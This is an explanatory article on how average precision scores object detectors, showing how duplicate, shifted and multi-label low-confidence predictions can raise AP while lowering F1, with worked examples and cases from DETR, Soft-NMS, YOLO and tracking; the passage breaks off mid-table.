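# When benchmark metrics reward degenerate behaviour: duplicate predictions, hedging and the limits of a single headline score

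## How object detectors are scored

Object detection is the task of finding and naming every object of certain kinds in an image. A detector draws a box around each object, while an instance segmentation model marks the object's pixels with a mask. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are collections of images whose objects human annotators have marked and labelled, and rank them mainly by one number, average precision (AP). AP reflects both how many of the marked objects a model finds and how many of its predictions are wrong, across all the confidence levels at which someone might use it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) still describes AP as the field's standard measure.

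Two models can have almost the same average precision (AP) and produce very different output. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026) trained six detectors to find apples in orchard photographs. Two of them, RT-DETR-L and YOLOv10n, scored 0.601 and 0.594 on a strict version of AP, and 0.951 and 0.950 on a lenient one. At a confidence threshold of 0.05, RT-DETR-L found 97% of the apples, but only 22% of its boxes were correct. The 183 validation images used for scoring contained 1,511 marked apples, so those rates imply roughly 6,500 boxes, or 4.3 for every apple.

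The paper attributes this to low-confidence false positives, but does not distinguish duplicate boxes on the same apple from boxes on leaves or sky. A threshold of 0.05 is also very permissive, and a grower would probably raise it. Still, counting apples from that output would give more than four times the true number, and neither average precision score would have revealed the error.

### Matching predictions to objects

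For each image, a model returns a list of predictions. Each prediction has a region (a box or a mask), a class label such as "apple" or "car", and a confidence score that ranks it against the others. The annotators' regions and labels are the ground truth.

A predicted region almost never matches the annotator's exactly, so evaluators measure how close it comes using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. IoU runs from 0, for regions that do not overlap, to 1, for identical ones. Evaluators compute it between boxes in object detection and between masks in segmentation (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020, *One Metric to Measure them All*). If a true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This prediction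 would meet the most common requirement, an IoU of at least 0.5.

The evaluation software then pairs predictions with objects. It works through one class at a time, starting with the most confident prediction, and gives each prediction the best-overlapping object that no earlier prediction has taken. The prediction is a true positive if the overlap reaches the required IoU, and a false positive if it doesn't or if no object remains. Unmatched objects are false negatives. Because the software only compares predictions with objects of the same class, a perfect outline of a car labelled "truck" is also a false positive.

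Each object can therefore match only once, and a second box on the same apple is a false positive however well it fits. This rule has applied since the first round, in 2005, of PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes), the annual competition that set the pattern for the field. The report on that round, *Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge Results* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2005), counts five detections of a single object as one correct detection and four false ones, and states that "it is the responsibility of the user's system to filter multiple detections". The organisers' later review, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues), repeats the rule almost word for word. The people who designed the scoring therefore regarded duplicates as errors from the start, but how much a duplicate lowers the score depends on where it falls in the ranking.

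### From a ranked list to average precision

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Recall is the share of objects that the model finds, TP / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. Both change as one reads further down the list of predictions, and the precision-recall curve plots one against the other.

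Suppose a photograph shows two apples and a model makes three predictions. The most confident one matches the first apple, the next is a duplicate of it, and the least confident matches the second apple. After the first prediction, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The duplicate lowers precision to 0.5 and leaves recall unchanged. The third prediction raises recall to 1 and precision to 0.67. On a real benchmark, the software pools a class's predictions from all the images, sorts them by confidence and repeats this calculation thousands of times. Plotting precision against recall gives a saw-tooth line that drops at every false positive and climbs again at every true positive.

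Evaluators usually smooth the teeth away by interpolation. At each level of recall they replace the measured precision with the highest precision found at that recall or any higher one:

interpolated precision at recall r = the maximum of p(r′) over all r′ ≥ r

Interpolating precision comes from the evaluation of search engines. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook chapter, justifies it on the grounds that almost anyone would look at a few more documents if doing so raised the share of relevant ones among those they had seen. Average precision (AP) is the area under the interpolated precision-recall curve. In the two-apple example, interpolated precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.67 from there to 1, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83, which is 0.17 lower than it would be without the duplicate.

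Confidence scores affect AP only by ranking the detections, so halving every score would leave AP unchanged. Precision-recall curves with very different shapes can also have the same area under them, and therefore the same AP. Oksuz and colleagues show this with three sets of detections for one image.

AP is calculated for a single class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all the classes in a benchmark, although many papers use "AP" for the mean too.

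Computer vision took the measure from information retrieval. The TREC evaluations of search systems had long summarised a precision-recall curve by averaging its interpolated precision at eleven levels of recall (0, 0.1, ..., 1). According to *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018), the VOC challenge adopted this method in 2007 to replace the area under an ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Everingham and colleagues write in their review that they asked competitors for confidence scores because a ranking shows how a method trades false positives against false negatives, and spares the organisers from "defining arbitrary costs" for each kind of mistake. In 2010 they replaced the eleven sampling points with every point on the curve, because the earlier version was too coarse to distinguish weak methods from one another.

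COCO (Common Objects in Context), a benchmark with 80 classes to VOC's 20, has a stricter test of position. Its software calculates AP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. The box in the earlier example, with an IoU of 0.67, would count as correct at the first four thresholds and as a false positive at the other six. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists this average as COCO's "primary challenge metric" and AP at the single threshold of 0.50 as the VOC metric. The average is the strict score in the apple study, and AP at 0.50 is the lenient one.

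Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin's COCO evaluation code (2015) reads the interpolated curve at 101 levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and enters a precision of zero for any level the model never reaches. For each class, it also keeps only the 100 most confident predictions per image. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) describes such a cap as a convenience that keeps evaluation fast, but treats it as a single limit shared by all classes. In practice, classes share a limit earlier, when a detector submits only its top predictions for the image. On benchmarks with far more classes than COCO, the cap can change a model's score.

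### Ten objects and ten predictions

*Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show how the penalty for an error depends on its rank. A model makes ten predictions for ten objects of one class, and nine of the predictions are correct.

If the wrong prediction is the most confident one, precision starts at zero, rises to 1/2 after the second prediction and 2/3 after the third, and ends at 9/10, where recall is also 0.9. Interpolation replaces each precision value with the highest precision at the same or higher recall, so all the earlier values become 0.9. The curve is then flat at 0.9 until recall reaches 0.9, and zero beyond that because the model never detects the tenth object. AP is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

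If the wrong prediction is instead the least confident, the nine correct ones come first, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9, and AP is 0.90. The tenth prediction lowers the measured precision from 1 to 0.9 but doesn't change recall. The interpolated precision at a recall of 0.9 is the highest precision measured there, which is still 1, so AP would be the same if the model had never made the tenth prediction.

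| The wrong prediction | AP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ranks first | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ranks last | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| is absent | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last three columns measure all the predictions together, regardless of their order. F1 combines precision and recall. These three scores improve when the wrong prediction is removed, but moving it to the bottom of the list is enough to improve AP.

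Jena and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows desirable, because a confident mistake should lower the score more than a low-confidence one. But they object that the low-confidence mistake doesn't lower it at all. Strictly, this is true only when no true positive of the same class ranks below the false positive, but such false positives collect in the low-confidence tail of the ranking. A model can place extra predictions there in case one of them matches, which the paper calls hedging.

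### Suppression, thresholds and F1

Most detectors naturally produce duplicates because they examine many positions in an image, and neighbouring positions tend to respond to the same object. Training encourages this. Jena and colleagues point out that in Mask R-CNN, a widely used segmentation model, one annotated object can serve as the right answer for several candidate positions.

The usual filter is non-maximum suppression (NMS). It keeps the most confident prediction and deletes all others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set IoU, then repeats this with the most confident remaining prediction until none are left. Softer versions lower the confidence of overlapping predictions instead of deleting them, which moves them down the ranking. NMS compares predictions only with one another, not with the ground truth, so it cannot distinguish two boxes on one apple from two boxes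 on two neighbouring apples. A lower IoU threshold therefore removes more duplicates but also deletes more correct predictions.

A person who puts a detector to use also has to choose a confidence threshold and ignore everything below it. The threshold, with the precision and recall that result, is the model's operating point. F1 condenses the two into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

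The harmonic mean lies close to the lower of its two components, so excellent recall cannot make up for very poor precision. In the second form of the equation, every false positive above the threshold adds one to the denominator, whatever its rank. For RT-DETR-L in the orchard, the published precision and recall at a threshold of 0.05 give an F1 of 0.36. YOLOv10n, which had nearly the same average precision, had an F1 of 0.78, the highest of the six models.

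F1 depends on the confidence threshold, which papers choose in different ways. Asad and colleagues applied the same value to all their models. *TargetFinder* (2026), a study of detectors for buttons and other elements of desktop screens, suggests plotting F1 against the threshold and choosing the best point. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents off beaches, selects the threshold on a separate set of validation images before scoring the test images. It uses F2 for this selection, which gives more weight to recall than F1 does. AP doesn't require choosing a confidence threshold. Some evaluators report both kinds of figure. The plan for a mobile robot in *Zephyron* (2026) uses the COCO average as its main summary and notes that precision and recall at the operating threshold "answer a different question".

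Average precision and F1 can diverge just as widely on COCO itself. Jena and colleagues compared Mask R-CNN with SOLOv2, a later segmentation model. SOLOv2 scored slightly higher on average precision (37.6 out of 100, against 37.2) but much lower on F1 (20.8, against 38.4).

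## How duplicates and second guesses raise average precision

SOLOv2 could match Mask R-CNN on average precision (AP) and still fall far behind on F1 because wrong predictions at the bottom of the ranked list lower only F1. Extra predictions there can even raise AP if some of them happen to match an object.

### One more guess at the bottom

Suppose a class has N objects and a model has made n predictions, k of them correct. The model then adds another prediction with lower confidence than the rest.

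If the new prediction is wrong, AP stays the same, as in the earlier example with ten objects. If it is right, recall rises to (k + 1)/N, and the area under the curve grows by a strip 1/N wide and (k + 1)/(n + 1) high:

gain in AP ≥ (1/N) × (k + 1)/(n + 1)

The gain can be larger because the new point may also raise interpolated precision at lower recall. It is tiny when the list is already long and mostly wrong, but it is never negative. Submitting every guess, however doubtful, therefore gives the highest possible AP, as long as the doubtful guesses rank last.

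COCO's software slightly reduces the gain from extra low-ranked guesses. It uses only 101 recall levels, so a class of 1,000 objects can need ten extra matches to reach the next level, and its cap of 100 predictions removes the lowest-ranked guesses from the longest lists. Even with these rules, adding a guess at the bottom of the ranking doesn't lower the score.

### Shifted copies

Jena and colleagues use the term spatial hedging for low-confidence predictions that are slightly shifted versions of a more confident one. Their example has four objects and four predictions. The first three are correct and the fourth is wrong, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.75, and AP is 0.75.

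The model then adds eight shifted copies of its predictions, all at lower confidence. The first three copies match nothing. The fourth, at rank eight, happens to land on the object the model had missed. Four of the eight predictions so far are correct, so precision at full recall is 4/8:

AP = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

The last four copies are wrong and do not change AP. AP has risen by 0.125, although the output now contains twelve outlines for four objects. The gain depends on the rank of the correct copy. AP would have been 0.95 with that copy at rank five and 0.83 with it at rank twelve.

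Copies can also help with objects the model has already found, because the original box may fail COCO's stricter IoU thresholds. If a box has an IoU of 0.67 and a shifted copy of it has an IoU of 0.82, the copy matches the object at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, where the original fails. At the four lowest thresholds, the original box matches the object and the copy is a duplicate, but it does no harm if it ranks low enough.

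### Second labels

Category hedging means reporting one outline under several classes. In an example from Jena and colleagues, a model correctly outlines a dog, a cat and a sheep in an image but labels the sheep "cat". AP is 1 for dogs, 1 for cats, because the real cat ranks above the mislabelled sheep, and 0 for sheep. The mean, mAP, is two thirds, which the paper gives as 0.66.

Now the model also reports each animal under the other two labels, at lower confidence. The sheep class had no predictions before and now has three. The correct one ranks last, where precision is 1/3, so AP for sheep becomes 1/3. The dog and cat lists gain only wrong predictions at the bottom, so their APs stay at 1. Mean AP rises to 0.78.

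Since non-maximum suppression (NMS) works within one class, an extra label survives it unless a more confident prediction with the same label overlaps it.

In both examples F1 moves the other way. The table counts all predictions together, without a confidence threshold.

| Output | AP or mAP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four predictions | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same, with eight shifted copies | 0.875 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
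| Three labelled animals | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The same, with six further labels | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

### When an extra prediction has a cost

These examples use a single image, which makes hedging look safer than it is. Benchmarks pool predictions from all images, so a duplicate can be the least confident prediction in its own image and still rank above a correct prediction from another.

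Suppose a class has ten objects spread over many images. A model finds nine with high confidence and the tenth, a distant car, with confidence 0.10. It produces no false positives, so AP is 1. If it adds ten duplicates with confidence 0.05, AP stays at 1. If the duplicates have confidence 0.20 instead, they push the distant car from rank 10 to rank 20, where precision is 10/20, and AP falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

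Jena and colleagues' claim that low-confidence false positives do not affect AP is therefore too strong. An extra box does not lower AP only if it scores below the true positives of its class in every other image. A real benchmark ranks low-scoring predictions from thousands of images together, so many hedges lower AP slightly. Their net effect depends on how often they match an object and how well the model ranks its uncertain predictions.

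Researchers can measure that net effect by changing how much of the tail a model submits. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) ran YOLOv8, a fast object detector, on COCO's validation images with three confidence cut-offs, dropping the boxes that scored below each one. AP was 51.2 with a cut-off of 0.05, 52.4 with 0.01 and 52.9 with 0.001. Including the boxes that scored between 0.001 and 0.05 therefore raised AP by 1.7 points, despite the false positives among them.

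Some of that gain comes from single, low-confidence detections of small or half-hidden objects in the tail, which a user might be glad to have. The experiment does not separate their contribution from that of hedging.

### Where the extra predictions come from

Hedging starts in training, when several positions are trained to predict the same object. In Mask R-CNN, these positions are anchors, the template boxes from which it starts its search. SOLO, the predecessor of SOLOv2, instead lays a grid over the image and trains every cell in an object's central region to predict that object. Jena and colleagues see this as a form of insurance, because a neighbouring position may succeed if the central one fails.

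*What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection* traces redundant predictions to this one-to-many training. It also finds that assigning each object to a single position eliminates duplicates only if the training procedure chooses that position using the predicted class score as well as location.

Suppression should remove the surplus, but its softer versions leave much of it in the list. The best known is Soft-NMS, which Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code*, proposed for objects that overlap, such as two horses side by side, where standard NMS may delete one of the two correct boxes. In the version used for most of their experiments, the confidence of an overlapping box changes as follows:

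new score = old score × exp(−IoU² / 0.5)

An exact copy, with an IoU of 1, keeps e⁻², or 13.5%, of its score, so a copy that starts at 0.80 drops to 0.11. Each later box that the method selects lowers the copy's score again if the two overlap. The method discards a prediction only when its score falls below 0.001, and many duplicates never get that low.

Soft-NMS raised AP by 1.1 to 1.3 points on COCO and by 1.7 on PASCAL VOC without retraining. Part of the improvement fits its stated purpose of detecting objects that overlap. With one detector, AP rose by 3 to 6% for animals that live in herds, such as zebras and sheep, and hardly at all for toasters and hair driers, which rarely appear in groups.

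Another part of Soft-NMS's gain looks more like the second chance a shifted copy provides. When Bodla and colleagues compared the best setting of each method, Soft-NMS gained about 0.6 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 1.8 points at 0.8. They explain that near misses are more common at strict thresholds, where a neighbouring box may fit well enough when the most confident one does not. They also noted the limit described above: a duplicate still hurts the score if it ranks above true detections after Soft-NMS lowers its confidence.

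Jena and colleagues ran one segmentation model with standard NMS and with Soft-NMS, then compared the precision-recall curves at an IoU threshold of 0.75. Soft-NMS produced 5 more true positives and 286 more false positives. All five new true positives lay in the tail of the curve, at recall levels of 0.7 or higher. The test used a cut-off of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.001, so the standard setting would have let through at least as many false positives.

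SOLOv2 uses its own soft suppression method, Matrix NMS, and keeps predictions with confidence as low as 0.05. Jena and colleagues compared Matrix NMS with standard suppression based on mask overlap, using the same trained network, for the class "airplane" on COCO's validation images. Matrix NMS raised AP by one point and tripled the number of false positives. Airplanes seem to be a favourable case for Matrix NMS. In a separate experiment with SOLOv2 trained on a smaller sample of COCO, replacing standard suppression with Matrix NMS raised mAP over all classes by only 0.2 points, from 26.2 to 26.3 after rounding, while F1 fell from 29.8 to 18.5.

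Category hedging usually happens at the last step, when a model converts its class scores into output. QueryInst, another segmentation model, reports the several highest-scoring classes for each mask. SOLOv2 reports every class whose score passes a threshold. Each object in these benchmarks belongs to one class, so at most one of a mask's labels can be right.

### Filling the empty slots in DETR

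The clearest case is DETR, a detector designed to eliminate duplicates, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. DETR makes exactly 100 predictions for every image. During training, an algorithm pairs each object with one of the 100 prediction slots, and the remaining slots learn to output "no object". The model should therefore report each object once and need no NMS.

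An average COCO image contains seven labelled objects, so most slots should be empty. But for their AP results, Carion and colleagues replaced each "no object" output with the slot's second-highest-scoring class, with the model's confidence in that class. They did this "to optimize for AP" and report a gain of 2 points over leaving out the empty slots. An average image then has 100 predictions, at least 93 of which must be wrong.

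DETR scored 42.0, tying with the strongest model of similar size from Faster R-CNN, the established detector that the paper used as its baseline. If DETR had left out its empty slots, it would have scored about 40 and come second.

Carion and colleagues also applied NMS to DETR's final output to check whether it still produced duplicates. AP fell slightly because NMS deleted some correct predictions, and they took this as confirmation that DETR doesn't need NMS. But AP is poorly suited to this check, because deleting duplicates from the bottom of the list cannot raise it. The result would be much the same with or without duplicates there.

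RT-DETR, which Zhao and colleagues developed from DETR, also turns a fixed number of slots into predictions without NMS. This may help explain RT-DETR-L's extra boxes in the orchard.

### Evaluation settings in 2026

Ultralytics, the company that maintains current YOLO models and one of the most widely used detection packages, still evaluates YOLO26 with a low default confidence cut-off of 0.001 and allows up to 300 detections per image. When someone runs the same model on their own pictures, the default cut-off is 0.25. The published score is therefore based on a cut-off 250 times lower than the one that determines which boxes a user sees by default.

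Ultralytics explains in its guide to confidence thresholds that validation uses the low value so that the precision-recall curve covers "nearly every possible operating point". A curve that stopped at 0.25 would omit the results for anyone who needs high recall and accepts more false alarms. Ultralytics also notes in its validation guide that a higher cut-off, such as 0.25, brings one of the error tables closer to real output but can lower mAP.

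The package prints precision, recall and mAP side by side, but it calculates precision and recall at the confidence threshold where F1 is highest, while mAP includes all boxes down to a confidence of 0.001. A user could easily assume the three numbers describe the same set of boxes.

Category hedging also persists. The current validation code enables an option that lets one box carry several labels. YOLO26 has an alternative output, trained to give one prediction per object without NMS, but evaluation uses the older one-to-many output by default. The NMS-free output can also list the same box under more than one class, though Ultralytics offers a separate setting to prevent this.

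### Gaming and selection

Jena and colleagues write that AP can be "gamed", but also that its weakness led "inadvertently" to designs with many false positives. These descriptions imply different motives. Gaming in the strict sense would mean submitting predictions one believes to be worthless in order to climb a ranking, and none of the designs above clearly fits that definition. Soft-NMS addressed a real failure on overlapping objects, and the 0.001 cut-off gives a fuller precision-recall curve. The DETR substitution comes closest, since its stated purpose was to raise AP, but Carion and colleagues disclosed both the step and the resulting gain.

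Selection explains more, because a researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one with the highest AP will drift towards long tails without intending to produce duplicates. The YOLOv8 experiment shows how this can happen. Zhao and colleagues varied both the confidence cut-off and the overlap at which NMS deletes a box. Raising the overlap limit leaves more overlapping boxes in the output. AP rose from 52.1 to 52.9 as the limit went from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.7, then fell to 52.8 at 0.8. The best combination was a limit of 0.7 with a confidence cut-off of 0.001, which are the current Ultralytics defaults.

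The extra boxes also take time to process. In the same experiment, NMS took more than twice as long with a cut-off of 0.001 as with 0.05. But Zhao and colleagues note that reported YOLO speeds usually exclude NMS time, so a developer would have seen no reason in either the accuracy or the speed figure to discard the extra boxes.

The choice of which detections to output changes with the metric. Carion and colleagues also used DETR for panoptic segmentation, in which every pixel must belong to one object or one background region. The main metric for this task, panoptic quality, scores a single finished map, so there is no ranked list to extend with extra detections. For this task, they discarded every detection with a confidence below 85%.

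## The case for keeping average precision

A defender of average precision (AP) can accept the DETR example without faulting the metric. AP scores a ranking, and the surplus predictions do little harm at the bottom of it. Anyone who doesn't want them can remove them by raising the confidence threshold, as Carion and colleagues did for panoptic segmentation.

### Errors at the top and at the bottom

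The defence of AP starts from its origin in search. Dave and colleagues describe a detector as retrieving predictions for a class from a whole collection of images, as a search engine retrieves documents. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2022) propose a rival metric in *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation*, but accept that AP's leniency towards low-ranked errors is reasonable for ranking problems such as searching for images by their content.

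In the earlier example of nine correct predictions and one wrong one, AP is 0.90 if the error ranks last, and it falls by 0.01 for every correct prediction ranked below the error. If the error is at rank six, four correct predictions rank below it and AP is 0.86.

Average precision (AP) makes sense if one imagines people reading down the model's ranked list of predictions. Suppose each person wants one particular object, chosen at random, and stops on reaching it. Before interpolation, AP is the mean precision of the part each person has read, counting zero for any object the model never finds. An error therefore lowers AP more the more people have to read past it, which is almost everyone near the top of the list and nobody at the very bottom.

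A confident error is also harder to remove. A user can remove a low-scoring false positive by raising the threshold slightly, which loses few correct predictions, but removing a high-scoring one means discarding everything ranked below it. F1 does not reflect this difference, which matters to anyone who can still adjust the threshold.

The analogy with search is weaker when a program acts on the whole output. Software that counts apples does not stop at the last correct box, so every duplicate above its threshold adds one to the count. AP's leniency suits users who read from the top or discard the lowest-ranked predictions, but only if they know where to stop.

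### Models with different confidence scales

AP depends only on the order of the predictions, not their scores. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) lists this among AP's deficiencies, but it is an advantage for comparing models. A score of 0.4 can mean near certainty from one model and a guess from another, so a threshold that suits the first may ruin the second's results.

Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, chose mean AP (mAP) partly for this reason. They used images of cowpea flowers and pods to test four models that detect whatever a written prompt describes. For flowers, they first tried 40 prompts on each model, varying the plant's name, colour, size and other details. On computer-generated images, a long prompt that also listed what to ignore raised the mAP of one model, YOLO World, from 0.14 to 0.43.

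Changing the prompt also changed the confidence scores. The same object could score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. The threshold that gave the best F1 differed widely between models as well:

| Model | Threshold with the best F1 |
|---|---|
| SAM3 | 0.41 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.30 |
| YOLO World | 0.24 |
| OWLv2 | 0.10 |

Lundqvist and colleagues note that a fixed threshold of 0.5 would keep most of SAM3's detections and remove nearly all of OWLv2's and YOLO World's. A comparison at that threshold would mostly have measured how high each model's scores are.

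Confidence scales also differ among detectors that don't use prompts. *ByteTrackV2* (2023), a system for following objects through video, separates high-scoring from low-scoring boxes at 0.2 for two of its 3D detectors but at 0.01 for a third. The third detector's scores are lower because it calculates each one as the geometric mean of two other scores.

This is a strong argument against giving every model the same threshold, but a weaker one against giving each model its own, which also removes the difference in scale. Lundqvist and colleagues had the data to do this, since they found the thresholds in the table on the same labelled synthetic images they used to compare prompts. But a score at a tuned threshold also depends on how well that threshold carries over to new images, whereas AP measures the quality of the ranking separately.

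The plant study also shows the limits of choosing prompts by mAP. On the synthetic images, OWLv2 scored almost zero with the prompt "a flower" and 0.471, its best result, with "a closed bud". The best of the study's longer prompts for OWLv2, which described an open flower, scored 0.364. The bud prompt also scored higher on real photographs, at 0.350 against 0.325. Lundqvist and colleagues nevertheless judged the bud prompt unsuitable for practical use, because it would also pick up undeveloped flowers and small green parts of the plant.

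It isn't clear that AP's leniency towards low-ranked false positives caused this, because the paper doesn't report how many false positives the bud prompt produced or where they ranked. Elsewhere in the study, false positives do seem to have lowered the score. Adding an empty prompt as a decoy class for YOLO World absorbed many of its spurious detections and, according to Lundqvist and colleagues, significantly improved its performance. Some of those detections had therefore probably ranked above correct ones.

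### Misses and false alarms

Any score at a single threshold has to set a price on a miss relative to a false alarm. F1 prices them equally. F2, which *RipBench* uses for dangerous currents off beaches, makes a miss four times as expensive:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

Suppose a detector searches for 100 objects, and its user is choosing between a high and a low threshold.

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 | F2 |
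|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

F1 favours the high threshold and F2 the low one for the same detector. A lifeguard might accept 50 more false alarms to catch 15 more dangerous currents, while someone counting apples would not. The PASCAL VOC organisers asked for ranked predictions to avoid choosing a threshold.

Otani and colleagues also concede that AP may be useful when little is known about how people will use a detector, because it leaves the balance between precision and recall to each developer. COCO fits that description, since its 80 classes serve no single application. *RipBench* has one purpose, so its designers could weight misses more heavily than false alarms in the main score. They also filled half of its 304 videos with similar water and viewpoints but no rip currents, to test realistically for false alarms.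 Screening is therefore a good reason to keep low-confidence predictions, but it doesn't require AP as the headline score.

### Trackers that use low-confidence boxes

Some software uses the tail of low-confidence detections directly. A tracker follows objects through a video, usually by running a detector on each frame and linking the boxes that belong to the same object. Many trackers used to discard boxes below a threshold such as 0.5, and so lost people who were briefly hidden. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian whose confidence score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as something blocks the view.

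ByteTrack uses an object's earlier motion to predict where it will appear in the next frame. It first matches existing tracks with boxes that score above a threshold, 0.6 by default. If a track still has no box, ByteTrack looks for a low-scoring one that overlaps the predicted position. It deletes low-scoring boxes that match no track, and only a high-scoring box can start a new track.

On MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with SORT, a simpler tracker that predicts motion in the same way. Tracking accuracy (MOTA), which subtracts misses, false positives and identity switches from a perfect score, rose from 74.6 with SORT to 76.6. Identity switches, where a tracker assigns a different identity to the same person, fell from 291 to 159. Among the low-scoring boxes that ByteTrack kept, there were notably more true positives than false ones, even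 in videos where most low-scoring boxes were wrong.

ByteTrack's matching procedure also improved most measures when applied to nine other trackers. The largest gain was for CenterTrack, whose IDF1, a measure of how well a tracker preserves identities, rose from 64.2 to 74.0 when the procedure replaced all of the original matching. That gain overstates the value of low-scoring boxes, because adding only the second step, which uses them, raised IDF1 to 64.8.

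*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, describes ByteTrack and its derivatives as central to the best current trackers. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, because it adds the second matching step to a tracker and keeps the other components fixed. HOTA, a score that balances detecting objects against linking them correctly, rose slightly on all three datasets, from 68.94 to 69.35 on MOT17, from 68.42 to 68.58 on the more crowded MOT20, and from 62.85 to 63.27 on DanceTrack, where people look alike and move unpredictably. On DanceTrack, a single matching step that included low-confidence boxes at a penalty did better still, at 63.58.

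*ByteTraX* (O'Shea-Wheller, 2026), a more recent successor to ByteTrack, goes further by letting every box above a single threshold compete equally instead of giving high-scoring boxes priority. In videos where objects enter and leave the frame, HOTA rose from ByteTrack's 62.6 to 64.1, and average identity switches fell from 91 to 58. Where the same objects stay in view throughout, HOTA rose from 68.4 to 74.0, and switches fell from 103 to 53. But *ByteTraX* also relaxed the overlap needed for a match and made it harder to start a new track, so the improvement cannot be attributed to low-confidence boxes alone.

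The tracking results are better evidence for keeping uncertain detections than for hedging. O'Shea-Wheller tested detection thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, all far above the 0.001 that Ultralytics uses to calculate AP. Even at 0.25, the new method did worse than ByteTrack on identity switches in deep-sea footage.

Duplicates are also of little use to a tracker such as ByteTrack once it has matched a person with a good box. For videos with a constant set of objects, O'Shea-Wheller added a step that treats a new track overlapping an existing one as a repeat detection and merges the two. This step and another that reconnects lost tracks together raised HOTA from 74.0 to 77.1 and cut identity switches from 53 to 30.

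### Where to cut the list

Users who choose their own threshold need to know where to set it and how clean the output will be. AP cannot help them choose, because extra predictions at the bottom of the ranking never lower it. As Jena and colleagues point out, every model's AP is therefore highest with no threshold. F1 usually peaks at an intermediate threshold, and optimal LRP, an alternative metric, comes with a recommended threshold for each class.

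AP also doesn't show how many false positives to expect, as the two apple detectors illustrate. A defender could reply that comparing them at one threshold is unfair if their confidence scales differ, and that the full precision-recall curve shows the precision available at every level of recall. Publishing the curve would help, but rankings use the area under it, which encourages long lists of predictions. When Otani and colleagues tuned a detector's suppression settings for mAP, the detector returned as many boxes as possible for most images. The benefit of longer lists is limited on COCO, where Dave and colleagues found that AP hardly changed when they allowed more than 100 predictions per image.

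A user who has the curve still needs a confidence threshold that works on new images, a difficulty Lundqvist and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. Someone who wants to find flowers in a real field must either borrow a threshold from synthetic images, where confidence scores may be distributed differently, or label some photographs. Labelling would give up the main attraction of these detectors, which is that they need no labelled examples. The researchers used a lenient IoU threshold of 0.5 because they cared more about accurate counts than exact box positions, but mAP doesn't measure whether the number of boxes is right.

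AP also depends on thresholds that developers apply before submitting their predictions. The 2022 MIDOG challenge asked for algorithms that find dividing cells in microscope images of tumours. According to the organisers' report, *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023), AP made the runner-up look better than the winner, although the winner's precision-recall curve was clearly superior. The runner-up had used a lower detection threshold, so its list included lower-scoring detections. The organisers suspect that all the entrants had dropped low-scoring detections before non-maximum suppression to save computing time. They took the result as support for using F1 as the main metric.

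Averaging precision only over the recall each model reached would not solve this because, as the organisers note, it would favour models with a high threshold. The remaining option is to require complete lists from every entrant. AP can then compare the rankings fairly, but entrants must also submit their low-confidence predictions, including any duplicates and second guesses.

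## The case for repairing the evaluation rules

The cell-detection challenge produced a misleading ranking because entrants cut off their lists of predictions at different points. This is a fault in the test conditions, which a stricter submission rule could fix without changing the formula for average precision (AP). Several research groups treat other inflated scores the same way, keeping AP or whichever metric their benchmark already uses and changing which predictions the evaluator accepts.

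### Classes that compete for places

LVIS is a detection benchmark with 1,203 classes, many of them rare. Its evaluation accepts at most 300 predictions per image, so a detector cannot submit even one prediction for every class. Detectors normally submit their most confident predictions. AP is meant to treat each class separately, but the limit means that a prediction for one class can push out a prediction for another.

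Dave and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has two classes and a limit of two predictions. Their imaginary detector is perfectly calibrated, so predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. It makes two predictions for class A with a confidence of 1 and one for class B with a confidence of 0.8.

| Predictions submitted | AP for A | Expected AP for B | Mean |
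|---|---|---|---|
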